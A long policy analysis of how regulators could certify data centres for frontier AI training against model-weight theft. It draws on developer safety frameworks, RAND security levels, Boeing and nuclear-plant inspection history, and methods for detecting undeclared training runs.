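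OpenAI applies stricter but less specific rules during training. The April 2025 edition of its *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before a model with High capability is released. A model with Critical capability also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that High capability triggers security controls in all three main risk categories, but that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capability. OpenAI had to work out much of that response in August 2026, when Astra was already in development.

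The requirements have since tightened. OpenAI applies its strictest security to Astra and to all work on hacking, and estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20 per cent to the computing used to run it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting the framework and introducing safeguards earlier in development. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, includes keeping models in isolated environments during research. The company does not appear to have published a replacement framework by early December.

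None of these documents appears to commit OpenAI to a RAND security level. OpenAI's governance framework describes a security programme aligned with ISO 27001 and supported by SOC 2 audits. The Foundation for American Innovation found that neither ISO 27001 nor SOC 2 was designed for frontier training sites.

The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ties its thresholds most directly to RAND's security levels (SLs). It recommends that the whole industry adopt roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. Google DeepMind warns that its own adoption may depend on what others do. The company may have revised the levels since.

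The table sets out the Anthropic and OpenAI rules.

| Developer and threshold | What the developer plans or requires | RAND level | Does it restrict training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: help with known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections | None | No fixed rule |
| Anthropic: help with new chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more uses | About SL4, recommended to the industry | No fixed rule |
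| Anthropic: automated AI research | Security research and close monitoring of its own development | About SL4, recommended to the industry | Delay, if conditions about competitors are met |
| OpenAI: High | Adequate safeguards before release | None apparent | Generally no |
| OpenAI: Critical | Adequate safeguards during development | None apparent | Yes |

A regulator could use SL4 as a starting point for automated AI research, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind both recommend that level for it. But it could not rely on the companies to reach SL4 on their own, because none of the three appears to have promised unconditionally to train a model that can automate AI research at that level. Their policies also apply to models and companies, and don't require a particular grade of building.

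### How far the comparison with laboratories works

Biology laboratories in the United States use a well-established system of four biosafety levels to match dangerous work to a suitable building. Harmless strains of the bacterium *E. coli* need only the basic precautions of level 1, whereas researchers grow tuberculosis bacteria at level 3 and work with the Ebola virus at level 4, in sealed suits or cabinets. The level also depends on the procedure, since spraying an organism into the air is riskier than looking at a dead sample. Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on this system.

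Matching a data centre to a model's capabilities would be like matching a laboratory to the organism it handles, except that the developer would have less information. Doctors usually know from earlier infections how dangerous an organism is, so a biologist can choose the right laboratory before opening the sample. An AI developer has to choose the data centre before the model exists and its capabilities can be measured.

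Some biology experiments are closer to AI training, because they can produce something more dangerous than the researchers expected. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice added a gene to the mousepox virus. The altered virus unexpectedly killed mice with natural resistance, and even some that had been vaccinated. The biosafety level of the original virus was a poor guide to the danger of the altered one.

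The handling of new diseases is a more useful precedent. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, US officials issued guidance telling laboratories to grow the virus only at biosafety level 3, but allowing many routine tests on patients' samples at level 2. They required more protection for work that would produce large amounts of the virus before they knew exactly how dangerous it was. An AI regulator could likewise require a hardened site for full-scale training of an unfamiliar kind of model and allow small experiments elsewhere.

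Biosafety levels mainly protect people from accidental infection, and separate rules protect dangerous organisms from thieves. Similarly, OpenAI's isolated test environments are meant to contain a model, and RAND's security levels are meant to prevent its theft. A site could be excellent at containing a model and still be easy to steal from, so the regulator would need to assess both.

Anthropic's experience also suggests caution about copying laboratories' fixed lists of precautions. Anthropic still uses ASLs to describe its current safeguards, but it has stopped listing the controls that future levels will need because it found such lists too rigid. It now prefers to specify the argument a developer must make and the attackers the developer must consider. That gives companies more freedom, but an inspector needs definite requirements to check, and an operator needs them to build a shielded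 hall.

The most useful lesson from laboratories may be to start with more protection and relax it later. If a finished model turns out to be harmless, the developer can move it to a cheaper site with little risk. Moving a dangerous model to a hardened site is urgent and expensive, and copies may remain at the original site.

### A worked choice of site

The costs and probabilities in this example are invented. A developer can train a model at an ordinary site or pay $30 million more to use a hardened one. If the model crosses a capability threshold at the ordinary site, the developer must pause the run or move it, which costs $500 million. The hardened site is secure enough for the model even if it crosses the threshold.

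If there is a 2 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, the expected cost of a pause or move is $10 million, so the ordinary site is cheaper. At 20 per cent the expected cost is $100 million, and the hardened site is clearly better. The break-even point is:

$30 million ÷ $500 million = 6 per cent

On these costs alone, the hardened site is worth using once the chance of crossing the threshold exceeds 6 per cent. The chance could easily be higher for a developer's largest new model. The choice would be closer for smaller runs and for modest updates to existing models.

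The quality of the tests also affects the choice of site. If a regulator pauses any run in which it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, the developer's decision depends on the chance of a pause. A model with a 3 per cent chance of crossing the threshold might have a 10 per cent chance of producing an unclear result. The expected cost is then $50 million, and the hardened site is the better option.

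Tests that miss dangerous models raise the break-even point. If they detect only half of the models that cross the threshold, the developer expects to pay for half as many pauses, so the break-even point doubles to 12 per cent. Poor tests therefore weaken the developer's financial reason to use a hardened site, while more dangerous models go undetected at ordinary sites.

A developer could also reserve space at a hardened site in case a run needs to move there. If this reduced the cost of an unplanned move to $150 million, the break-even point would rise to 20 per cent, ignoring the price of the reservation. The developer would save money on more runs, but thieves would have longer to steal the model before it moved.

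So far the calculation has left out theft. Suppose thieves have a 10 per cent chance of stealing a model that crosses the threshold at the ordinary site, and a 2 per cent chance at the hardened one. The hardened site then prevents 8 per cent of the harm on average, and the break-even chance becomes:

$30 million ÷ ($500 million + 0.08 × harm from theft)

| Harm if the dangerous model is stolen | Average harm prevented when a model crosses | Break-even chance of crossing |
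|---|---|---|
| Not counted | $0 | 6% |
| $1 billion | $80 million | 5.2% |
| $10 billion | $800 million | 2.3% |
| $100 billion | $8 billion | 0.35% |

At the highest figure, the ordinary site would make sense only if the developer were more than 99.6 per cent sure that its model would stay below the threshold. No current forecasting method could support that much confidence for a frontier model, so a regulator that believed the figure would send every frontier run to a hardened site. If the regulator instead expected a theft to cause $1 billion of harm, the choice of site would still depend heavily on the forecast.

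The developer would reach a different answer from the regulator because it bears only part of the harm. Suppose a theft causes $10 billion of harm and the developer bears 5 per cent of it. The developer would break even on the hardened site if the run had about a 5.6 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, compared with 2.3 per cent for society. For a run with a 4 per cent chance, the developer would save money at the ordinary site, even though the hardened site would be better overall. A rule on where to train would change the decision in such cases.

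All of this assumes that a hardened site is available. If the developer had to wait for one and the delay cost $200 million, the extra cost would be $230 million instead of $30 million. The break-even chance would rise to 46 per cent without counting theft, and to about 18 per cent with $10 billion of harm. A shortage of hardened sites could therefore affect the choice far more than their higher price does.

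## How inspectors would establish that a site meets its tier

A hardened site protects a model only if its walls, networks and staff work as the operator described them to the regulator. Inspectors would have to check this before the first training run and keep checking as the site grows. Nobody has yet inspected training data centres this way, so the best evidence comes from the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of Boeing's factories, mock attacks on US nuclear sites, the FedRAMP programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) for US defence contractors.

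### The certification cycle

A site would probably go through six steps, some of them many times.

| Step | What inspectors learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | Whether the drawings, network plans, supplier list and staffing rules meet the tier | Builders' mistakes and the habits of future staff |
| Inspection of the finished site | Whether shielding, doors, alarms and equipment work as designed | Backdoors in hardware and faults behind finished walls |
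| Simulated attack | Whether guards, software and staff stop a real attempt | Methods the testers don't know or may not use |
| Continuous monitoring | Who opened what, and which software each machine runs | Anything the operator does not log |
| Re-inspection after a change | Whether the new parts, and their links to the old ones, meet the tier | Changes the operator does not report |
| Suspension and repair | Whether the operator has fixed a fault | Theft that happened before anyone found the fault |

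Some checks are possible only during construction. Builders cover a room's shielding with wall panels and bury the conduits between buildings, so an inspector who first arrives on opening day has to rely on photographs. Other requirements are easy to measure in a finished building. An inspector can test a shielded rack by putting a radio transmitter inside it and a receiver outside. An inspector can also trip an alarm sensor and time the guards' response. The SL5 Standard gives them five minutes where sensitive material is in the open, and 15 minutes where staff lock it in approved containers before leaving the room. A hall of running accelerators is probably closer to the five-minute case.

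The first hall on a campus deserves the most attention, because an operator that copies its layout will also copy its mistakes. Aircraft makers use a similar check, the first article inspection, to test whether a production process can make a part correctly from the start. The US transport department's inspector general reported in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (DOT OIG, 2024) that the FAA does not require its inspectors to review these checks.

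Chips that can prove which firmware they are running would let inspectors check every accelerator instead of a sample. But this proof relies on keys that the manufacturer put into the chip, so it would not reveal whether a foreign state had already infiltrated the manufacturer.

### What a mock attack can prove

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stages mock attacks on commercial nuclear plants, and a 2005 law required it to test each one at least every three years. A trained team with laser weapons tries to reach equipment whose destruction could damage the reactor core. The plant's operator knows the date in advance, partly because it needs a second armed shift to guard against real intruders during the exercise.

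In the decade before the September 2001 attacks, the mock attackers exposed significant weaknesses in nearly half of the tests. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2003 that even those tests had been unrealistic. Plants had used more guards than on a normal day, the attackers had no training in terrorist tactics, and some participants carried rubber guns. Failures have been much rarer since then. Better security probably explains part of the improvement, but guards may also have become good at a familiar exercise.

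Guards can also cheat on security tests. In 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general reported that guards at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee had seen computer simulations of the mock attacks shortly before a test. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them 82 years old, cut through the fences at the same plant and reached the building that stores its weapons-grade uranium.

A few failed test attacks are also weak evidence that a site is secure. If attackers had a 30 per cent chance of getting into a site on each attempt, the site would still repel three independent attacks in a row about 34 per cent of the time (0.7³). To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a break-in is below 10 per cent per attempt, inspectors would need to see 29 independent attacks all fail. Few operators would tolerate that many full exercises, though testers could repeat smaller ones, such as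 trying to follow an employee through a door.

The regulator could place a large dummy file where the model's weights would normally be and ask a team to try to steal it. Using a dummy file would keep the real model out of the testers' hands. Some testers could start outside the data centre, while others could start with an ordinary employee's pass and password to show how far a dishonest insider could get.

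However, testers work within the law and a contract, so they cannot threaten an engineer's family or tamper with a chip two years before delivery. A successful attack therefore proves that a site does not meet its tier, but a failed one is only weak evidence that it does.

### Why more than 300 audits did not fix Boeing's factories

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 soon after take-off. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier. Investigators could not find the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place. Factory workers had removed the plug so that others could do repairs. *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*, by the US accident investigator NTSB, attributes the accident to Boeing's failure to train and supervise staff well enough to document such removals and put the parts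 back.

A data centre could fail in the same way. A technician might open a shielded rack or switch off an alarm for an urgent repair, then go home without undoing the change. A month earlier, an inspector comparing the building with its drawings would have found nothing wrong.

The NTSB also named the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as a contributing factor. According to CBS News, the NTSB found that the FAA had not ensured that Boeing dealt with "repetitive and systemic" problems in its process for removing parts.

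The FAA's rules required 18 audits a year of Boeing and its suppliers, or 54 over three years, and the agency carried out more than 300 in that time. But final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves over 6,800 processes. Even if each audit had covered a different one, inspectors would have seen less than 5 per cent of them.

DOT OIG found several reasons why the audits achieved so little:

- Inspectors chose what to examine from their own experience and from whatever was happening on the factory floor. New inspectors often knew only a narrow area and tended to stay in it.
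- They rarely came unannounced or outside the first shift from Monday to Friday, so they could not see tasks that Boeing did at other times, such as pressurising aircraft.
- Boeing had data on which areas, workers and shifts produced the most faulty work on the 787, but the FAA did not ask for it when it assessed risks at that plant.
- The FAA kept no full record of which processes it had audited, so it could not calculate how often they failed.

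After the accident, the FAA inspected more intensively. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024) describes a six-week audit by about 35 FAA staff at Boeing's 737 factory and at a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems. Boeing had about 48 hours' notice, instead of the usual one to two weeks. The FAA alleged 97 breaches of the rules by Boeing and 21 by Spirit. Fortune (2024) reported that Boeing failed 33 of the 89 aspects of production that the FAA reviewed at the factory.

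The two kinds of audit are hard to compare, because the FAA was looking for problems after an accident and had many more people on site. Even so, the FAA had been auditing Boeing about a hundred times a year, and it found dozens of alleged breaches once it inspected more closely. The number of visits would therefore be a poor measure of oversight at a data centre. A regulator would do better to list every process that affects the weights, record when somebody last checked each one, and send inspectors at night and at weekends.

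Monitoring can cover some of the time between visits. Under FedRAMP's established process, cloud companies scan their systems for known flaws every month and undergo an independent assessment every year. At its highest level, the SL5 Standard calls for accelerators to prove continually that they are running approved code, and for logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

Neither method would fully show what happens at a training site, because security tools cannot inspect much of the traffic between accelerators. The Foundation for American Innovation found that operators have no common vocabulary for events such as theft of weights or tampering with checkpoints. Without one, an operator might report an event as a security incident while another records the same kind of event as a hardware fault, and a regulator could not compare the two sites.

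### Re-inspection and suspension

When a data centre operator adds a hall, it could install and test chips there but keep sensitive weights out until inspectors had approved the hall and its connections to the rest of the site. Boeing is opening its newest assembly line, the 737 North Line, in a similar way. The company cleared a key regulatory hurdle for the line in November 2026, but it must still complete an FAA audit before it delivers aircraft from it (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*). This lets Boeing prepare the new line while its existing ones keep running.

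Staff at a large site replace parts every day, so a regulator could not inspect every change. It could let the operator replace parts with equivalent ones, require notice of new software or suppliers, and require an inspection before the operator adds a building, opens an outside connection or admits another tenant. Small changes can add up to a large one, so each certificate would also need an expiry date.

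When a site fails an inspection, remedies less drastic than complete closure matter because officials may hesitate to shut a site that several developers use. An AI regulator could lower the site's tier, close one hall or forbid new covered runs while existing work continued. The FAA took a similar approach after the door-plug accident, when it limited Boeing's production of the 737 Max to 38 aircraft a month. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the agency had raised the limit to 47 by summer 2026.

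Suspension works less well for data centres than for aircraft, because a grounded aircraft cannot crash but weights at a suspended site can still be stolen. The order would have to specify who may keep the weights, where, and how quickly the operator must fix the fault. The deadline might be an hour for an open internet connection and months for a defect in the shielding.

The regulator should also decide in advance how an operator can regain its tier. In 2019, after two fatal crashes, the FAA took away Boeing's right to make the final safety checks on its own 737 Max aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In October 2024 the agency still had no criteria for returning that right.

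The FAA later found a sensible way to decide whether Boeing could resume making the final checks itself. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA took turns making them, a week at a time. Their findings were similar, so in July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume the checks for all of these aircraft. But Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the results, so its staff may have been more careful during the trial than they will be in a few years.

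### Who should certify sites

A government agency has the strongest claim to certify the most sensitive sites. It can demand documents, receive intelligence about attackers and punish an operator that lies. It also loses no fees by refusing a certificate. Its main difficulty would be recruitment, since inspectors would need to understand accelerators, networks and physical security, and AI companies pay such people very well. *Certified Safe* classes hiring skilled staff as an uncertain obstacle to the whole scheme.

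Private auditors could add capacity. Under FedRAMP, cloud companies generally choose and pay an accredited assessor, and the government reviews the assessor's work. That government review can become a bottleneck. In summer 2025 the agency that runs FedRAMP reported that it had cut the average wait from more than a year to about five weeks. It had approved 114 services in under ten months, more than twice as many as in the previous financial year. These figures do not show whether the newly approved services are secure.

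The US Defense Department's CMMC programme began requiring outside assessments before there were enough assessors. The department estimated that about 76,600 organisations would eventually need a private assessment every three years, but in late 2025 fewer than 100 firms were authorised to do them. Even 100 firms would each have had to complete about 255 assessments a year. There are only dozens of large AI training sites, so the queue for them would be shorter. But very few firms could judge a site at SL4 or SL5, and those same firms might be advising operators on how to build one.

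Salvador opposes private regulators for AI. He argues that there would be too few projects to support a competitive market, that private firms would have little reason to share what they learned and might close at any time, and that developers' secrets are too sensitive to share with them. These objections apply most strongly to approving models. A site auditor doesn't need to see a model's design, and a security firm can earn most of its income from work on other kinds of building. Private auditors would still have a conflict of interest, because an auditor that fails a customer's site may lose that customer. The regulator could reduce this conflict by assigning auditors to sites and paying them from a common fund.

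The operator is the cheapest certifier, knows the site best and is there every day, but Boeing also illustrates the risk of self-certification. At some Boeing facilities, workers may inspect the quality of their own work, and the FAA told Senate staff that this appeared to pose an inherent conflict of interest.

In a more extreme case, from defence contracting, a company called MORSECORP gave itself a cybersecurity score of 104 in 2021, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told it that the true score was −142. According to the US Justice Department, the company did not correct its official score until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena, and it later paid $4.6 million to settle the case. The case shows how wrong an unchecked self-assessment can be, though one company's conduct can't show how often contractors misreport.

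The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, relies on self-certification at the level where attackers are most capable. It takes its rules for secure rooms from the intelligence directive ICD 705, under which a government official accredits each room, but assigns that job to the company's chief security officer or site security manager. It also replaces government security clearances with the company's own sensitivity levels, so the company would approve both the room and the people who enter it.

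They leave open whether private self-certification provides "meaningful security assurance" compared with government accreditation, and what the answer implies for a site's real security. The SL5 Task Force also lists the question as open in the web edition of the Standard.

If a company's own security chief certifies the site, the company can start work without waiting for an agency. The chief can also spot problems that a visitor would miss. However, the chief may have chosen the design, and may report to executives who want the next training run to start on time. A regulator could still treat the chief's signature as a sworn statement that the site meets the rules, with penalties for lying, but it should have somebody independent inspect the site.

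CMMC offers one model for dividing the work. Contractors assess themselves at its lowest level, accredited firms do many of the assessments at the middle level, and government assessors handle the highest. For AI sites, private auditors could certify tiers up to about SL3, where established standards cover more of the requirements. Government inspectors could concentrate on the few hardened sites.

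### When an operator drops a required measure

An operator may meet every requirement on inspection day and neglect them afterwards. Salvador sorts the obstacles to his scheme into shallow ones, which are readily solvable, deep ones, which need much more work, and "blurry" ones, whose seriousness nobody can yet judge. He calls neglect of required safety and security measures blurry because regulators would probably catch some of it but might struggle to verify every measure in a complex security system.

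Developers and their staff may cut corners without any sinister motive. Salvador imagines a developer that finds frequent testing expensive and starts to test only at major checkpoints. In a secure building, staff might prop open a slow double door or share an escort's pass. Deadlines make such shortcuts more likely. When Boeing surveyed about 2,100 manufacturing staff in May 2024, only 47 per cent agreed that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards. AI developers also race to release models, and the people guarding the weights may feel the same pressure.

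Salvador first replies that routine or random audits could detect neglect. Boeing's record supports this only if the audits are well designed. Physical measures are the easiest to check by surprise, since an inspector can see at once whether a door is open or a guard is missing. Neglect inside the network is harder to find. An administrator could widen employees' access to the weights for a busy month and narrow it again before the audit. Inspectors would need logs that the administrator cannot edit, and would have to compare those logs with what staff say.

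He also suggests that regulators might notice changes in a public model's behaviour. Such changes could reveal that a developer has removed safety training, but they would not show whether the data centre is physically secure.

He next argues that a certificate may deter thieves even if the operator has quietly dropped some measures, because a large theft takes substantial resources to attempt and the thieves would expect it to fail. That may work against criminals looking for an easy target, but a capable state would study the site first, perhaps with an employee's help, and could discover the lapses before the regulator did.

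Salvador's third safeguard is incident investigation. If investigators found neglect after a theft or accident, the operator could face fines and closer scrutiny. This safeguard is much weaker for data centres than for aircraft. Everyone on the Alaska Airlines flight knew that something had gone wrong, and investigators could examine the aircraft. A theft of weights may go unnoticed and so never be investigated. Regulators would therefore also have to investigate near misses, such as an unexplained transfer of data or a missing storage device.

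The fine needed to deter cheating also depends on the chance of detection. Suppose, using invented figures, that an operator saves $30 million by dropping a security measure and has a 5 per cent chance of being caught. A fine would have to exceed $600 million to outweigh the saving. If better audits raised the chance to 25 per cent, a fine of just over $120 million would be enough. Boeing's history is a reason for some caution about relying on large penalties. In 2021 the company agreed to pay over $2.5 billion in a case about fraud in the certification of the 737 Max, and the door plug failed three years later. That failure concerned factory work rather than the aircraft's design approval, which was the subject of the fraud case, so the penalty may still have deterred further fraud.

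Employees could be the regulator's best source of information. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions only during laboratory tests, and regulators learned of this in August 2015 from an employee who disobeyed his supervisors. Salvador recommends stronger protection and rewards for AI company staff who report violations, since they might otherwise lose valuable shares. To encourage companies to report their own violations, the FAA waives civil penalties for accidental breaches if the manufacturer reports them promptly, stops them and prevents a repeat.

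Salvador's "blurry" label seems fair for guards, doors and shielding, which surprise visits can check reasonably well. It is probably too optimistic for access to the weights, because a few hours of neglect could allow a theft, and both the neglect and the theft might leave no visible trace.

### How to inspect without creating a new leak

An inspector who learns in detail how a site works could help somebody break into it. The risk is greatest for a regulator that covers the whole industry, because it would hold information on the weaknesses of every major site. *Certified Safe* recommends limits on how many of the regulator's staff can access model weights, protection for companies' confidential information, and a waiting period before an official may join an AI company.

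Inspectors have little need to see the weights to certify a site. They need to know who can open the file that holds them, whether the system records each attempt and whether anyone can copy the file out. They can test this with a dummy file. Salvador also wants the regulator to have full access to finished models, so that it can repeat the developer's safety tests. Officials could run those tests at the certified site, because a copy sent to the regulator's own computers would need the same protection as the original.

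The SL5 Standard requires the operator to escort visitors in Red Zones and log everything they do. If this rule applied to inspectors, the operator would always know what they were examining and could delay a surprise visit by taking an hour to find an escort.

The operator could vet a small group of government inspectors in advance and admit them in pairs, which would keep the rule that nobody is alone in the zone. At the largest sites, inspectors could work on the premises permanently. They would learn the site's routines and see the night shift. But they might become too friendly with the people they oversee, so the regulator would need to rotate them.

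Attackers could also exploit the inspectors' own equipment. The SL5 Standard permits no wireless devices in the Red Zone. Inspectors could use instruments that stay at the site, and take away only notes that a second official had checked for secrets. The full results of a simulated attack would show a real attacker how to break in. The regulator could leave them in a safe at the site and keep only the grade, the deadline for repairs and a code that would reveal any later change to the results.

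A public list of each site's tier would let developers and investors compare sites, but thieves could also use it to find the weakest ones and see when a site has lost its tier. The regulator could publish the tier that each site normally holds. If a site is temporarily downgraded, the regulator could tell only the developers who use it until the operator has fixed the fault.

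## Training outside certified sites, and what happens after training

Inspectors can examine only the data centres they know about. A developer might train a covered model at an uncertified site, perhaps because the hardened ones are full, and the regulator would need a way to notice. *Certified Safe* calls this "unsanctioned development" and rates it a "shallow" challenge, meaning that regulators can readily solve it. Salvador gives a worse rating, "deep", to the decay of compute thresholds, which occurs because training gets cheaper every year and dangerous models slip below any fixed limit. The two problems are connected because a regulator that lowers the threshold must find smaller training runs.

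### How a regulator could find an undeclared run

A regulator could combine several kinds of evidence, only some of which are available now.

| Evidence | What it could show | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from site owners | Where large clusters are, and their capacity | Easy to collect if the law requires it |
| Satellite images and power data | Where big sites are, and roughly how big | Researchers already use it |
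| Cloud companies' customer records | Who rented chips, and how much computing they used | Records exist, but matching them to authorizations is a proposal |
| Location checks on chips | The country or region a chip is in | Demonstrated, but not compulsory |
| Chips that restrict their own use | Whether a job follows agreed rules | A design |

Salvador relies partly on site reports. Only a few data centres can train frontier models, and when he wrote, a US executive order required their owners to report each cluster's location and capacity. That order is no longer in force, so a regulator would need a new reporting requirement and a way to find any site that an owner left out.

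Epoch AI's satellite tracking shows that outsiders can find the largest sites, but runs near Salvador's threshold are harder to spot. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 imply about 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the roughly 32,000 chips that could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would draw about 27 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a commercial data centre. Images of cooling equipment and substations can't show whether the chips inside are training a model or answering users' questions. But a data centre usually takes much longer to build than a model takes to train, so a regulator that watches construction has a good chance of finding a large site before anyone can use it.

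Many developers rent their chips from compute providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these providers keep records of large customers, verify what they are doing and refuse service to those who break the rules. Providers already have billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to distinguish large-scale training from other work and measure the computing it uses, without reading the customer's code or data. This information would not show what data the model was trained on, or whether the developer had run a required safety test.

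The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes how these records could be used to block unreported training. The developer would notify its government before training a highly capable model, and the provider would confirm the notification before granting access to large amounts of computing. To enforce a site tier, the provider would also need to check that the Training Authorization names the building where the job will run. That check would also catch innocent mistakes, such as scheduling software sending work to whichever site has free chips.

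These checks can miss training that is split between providers, because each provider sees only its own part of a customer's work. Salvador worries that a developer could train half a model on one cloud order and the rest on another. He would license training near the threshold as well as above it, and the regulator would also have to compare records from different providers. Some leading developers run their own data centres, so the provider and the customer are the same company. Heim and colleagues would apply the rules to internal use too, but the company would then be reporting on itself. They also consider reliably classifying disguised work an unsolved problem.

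The most serious gap is training abroad. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can rent capacity in another jurisdiction, and Heim and colleagues consider adoption by several countries essential for this reason. A national regulator could still punish a developer based in its own country for training elsewhere, but it would have little power over a foreign developer.

### Chips that report their location or limit their use

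To check a chip's location, a trusted server at a known place sends it a signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from within about 1,500 kilometres. Closer servers can narrow the area, though probably not to a particular building. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, points to demonstrations of this method on Nvidia's H100 chips.

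The feasibility of large-scale chip tracking is disputed. In March 2026 the US chip industry's trade association called tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the requirements, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do it. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. It already has a monitoring tool for customers, announced in December 2025, that could indicate which country a chip is in.

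Foster's bill, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of checking. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists on-site audits, certificates from a US company that controls the chips, and location signals as acceptable methods. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the bill would join the Senate's annual defence bill, and Congress was still negotiating the final text in November. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits are optional and need only be periodic, which could give an owner time to prepare. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point matches experience with announced audits at Boeing.

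The Act would be of limited use for site certification. The text Rehman quotes covers chips that companies export or transfer within a foreign country, so it would not reveal an undeclared training run inside the United States. Knowing which country a chip is in also does not show whether it is in a certified hall.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a much more ambitious design. Each AI chip would share a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor, which could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing or block work that broke agreed rules. A site certification scheme might use a rule that lets a chip join a covered run only if the regulator's licence names its data centre. No manufacturer appears to sell chips like this. Older chips without these features would remain in use for years, so Aarne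 and Petrie also propose an international registry of chip factories, powerful chips and data centres.

Experts disagree about whether rival states could ever trust such hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". As a simpler step, it suggests fitting existing sites with tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the links between chips. These could show patterns of activity but not what the chips were calculating.

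Even excellent chips would not replace a hardened site. Aarne and Petrie suggest that testers examine a random sample of finished devices, for example one in a thousand. If somebody had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance that at least one would be in the sample is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

Secret large-scale training would require many compromised chips, so testing a sample of chips protects against it. But stealing a model might require only one, and the testers would have a 0.1 per cent chance of picking it.

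### Is detection really a shallow problem?

Salvador's case rests partly on incentives. Frontier models become outdated within about a year, so a developer regularly needs new approvals. If a regulator caught it cheating and examined its next model more slowly, the developer could soon fall behind. He concludes that only extraordinary circumstances are likely to tempt a company to cheat. He also accepts that the temptation grows as developers approach immensely valuable AI, which is when a hidden run would matter most.

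Events since 2024 suggest that a regulator should not assume it knows where every large cluster is, because even Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, may have lost track of some of its chips. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted in congressional hearings that some had ended up in China. His defence was that the company did not know. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that senators of both parties questioned him on 3 December about smuggling and about sales to Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore.

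Smuggling chips abroad differs somewhat from hiding a frontier training run at home, however. A smuggler only has to get the chips past the exporting country's officials, and the receiving country may not want to help stop the smuggling. A developer would have to hide the run for months from the electricity company, the planning authority, the chip supplier and its own staff.

The government and Nvidia have started to close some of the gaps. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers who report illegal exports (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). A similar reward for reporting undeclared training would cost little. In November Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies to verify the identity and location of people using its advanced chips (*Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, 2026). Neither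 measure would include a check for a Training Authorization, but a regulator could use the same records to make one.

"Shallow" therefore seems right for the largest runs in a country that operates the scheme, but it is too optimistic for runs abroad or close to the threshold. Salvador lists better tracking of computing use among his three most urgent recommendations, so he evidently did not think the tools were ready.

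### Why the threshold problem is deeper

When *Certified Safe* appeared, training a model with the abilities implied by 10²⁶ FLOP cost over $150 million. Salvador cites a forecast that this would fall to $1 million by 2028 and below $100,000 before 2030. Better algorithms account for part of the decline and cheaper computing for the rest, since the computing power that a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years. If that trend and the eight-month halving in computing needs had both continued for the 28 months to December 2026, the cost would now be:

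$150 million ÷ (2^(28/8) × 2^(28/24)) ≈ $6 million

A fixed threshold would increase the regulator's workload, because cheaper chips would bring more companies above it. Lowering the threshold to keep covering models with a given ability would eventually mean regulating anyone with a few chips, which cost about $30,000 each in 2024.

Later research suggests the decline may be slower for small developers. Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the past improvement came from methods that help larger models more, so efficiency has risen less at small scale. In that case $6 million is probably too low. Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that better methods let more people reach an existing level of ability but also let the richest developers go beyond it, so the largest companies will usually discover a dangerous ability first. The regulator would then have some time to study it before others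 caught up.

These arguments delay the problem without solving it, and "deep" still looks like the right label. Salvador's most practical suggestion is a series of thresholds, with simple reporting at the bottom and the full certification process at the top. This would suit site certification well, because a regulator could require hardened sites only for the top group and rely on customer records for the rest.

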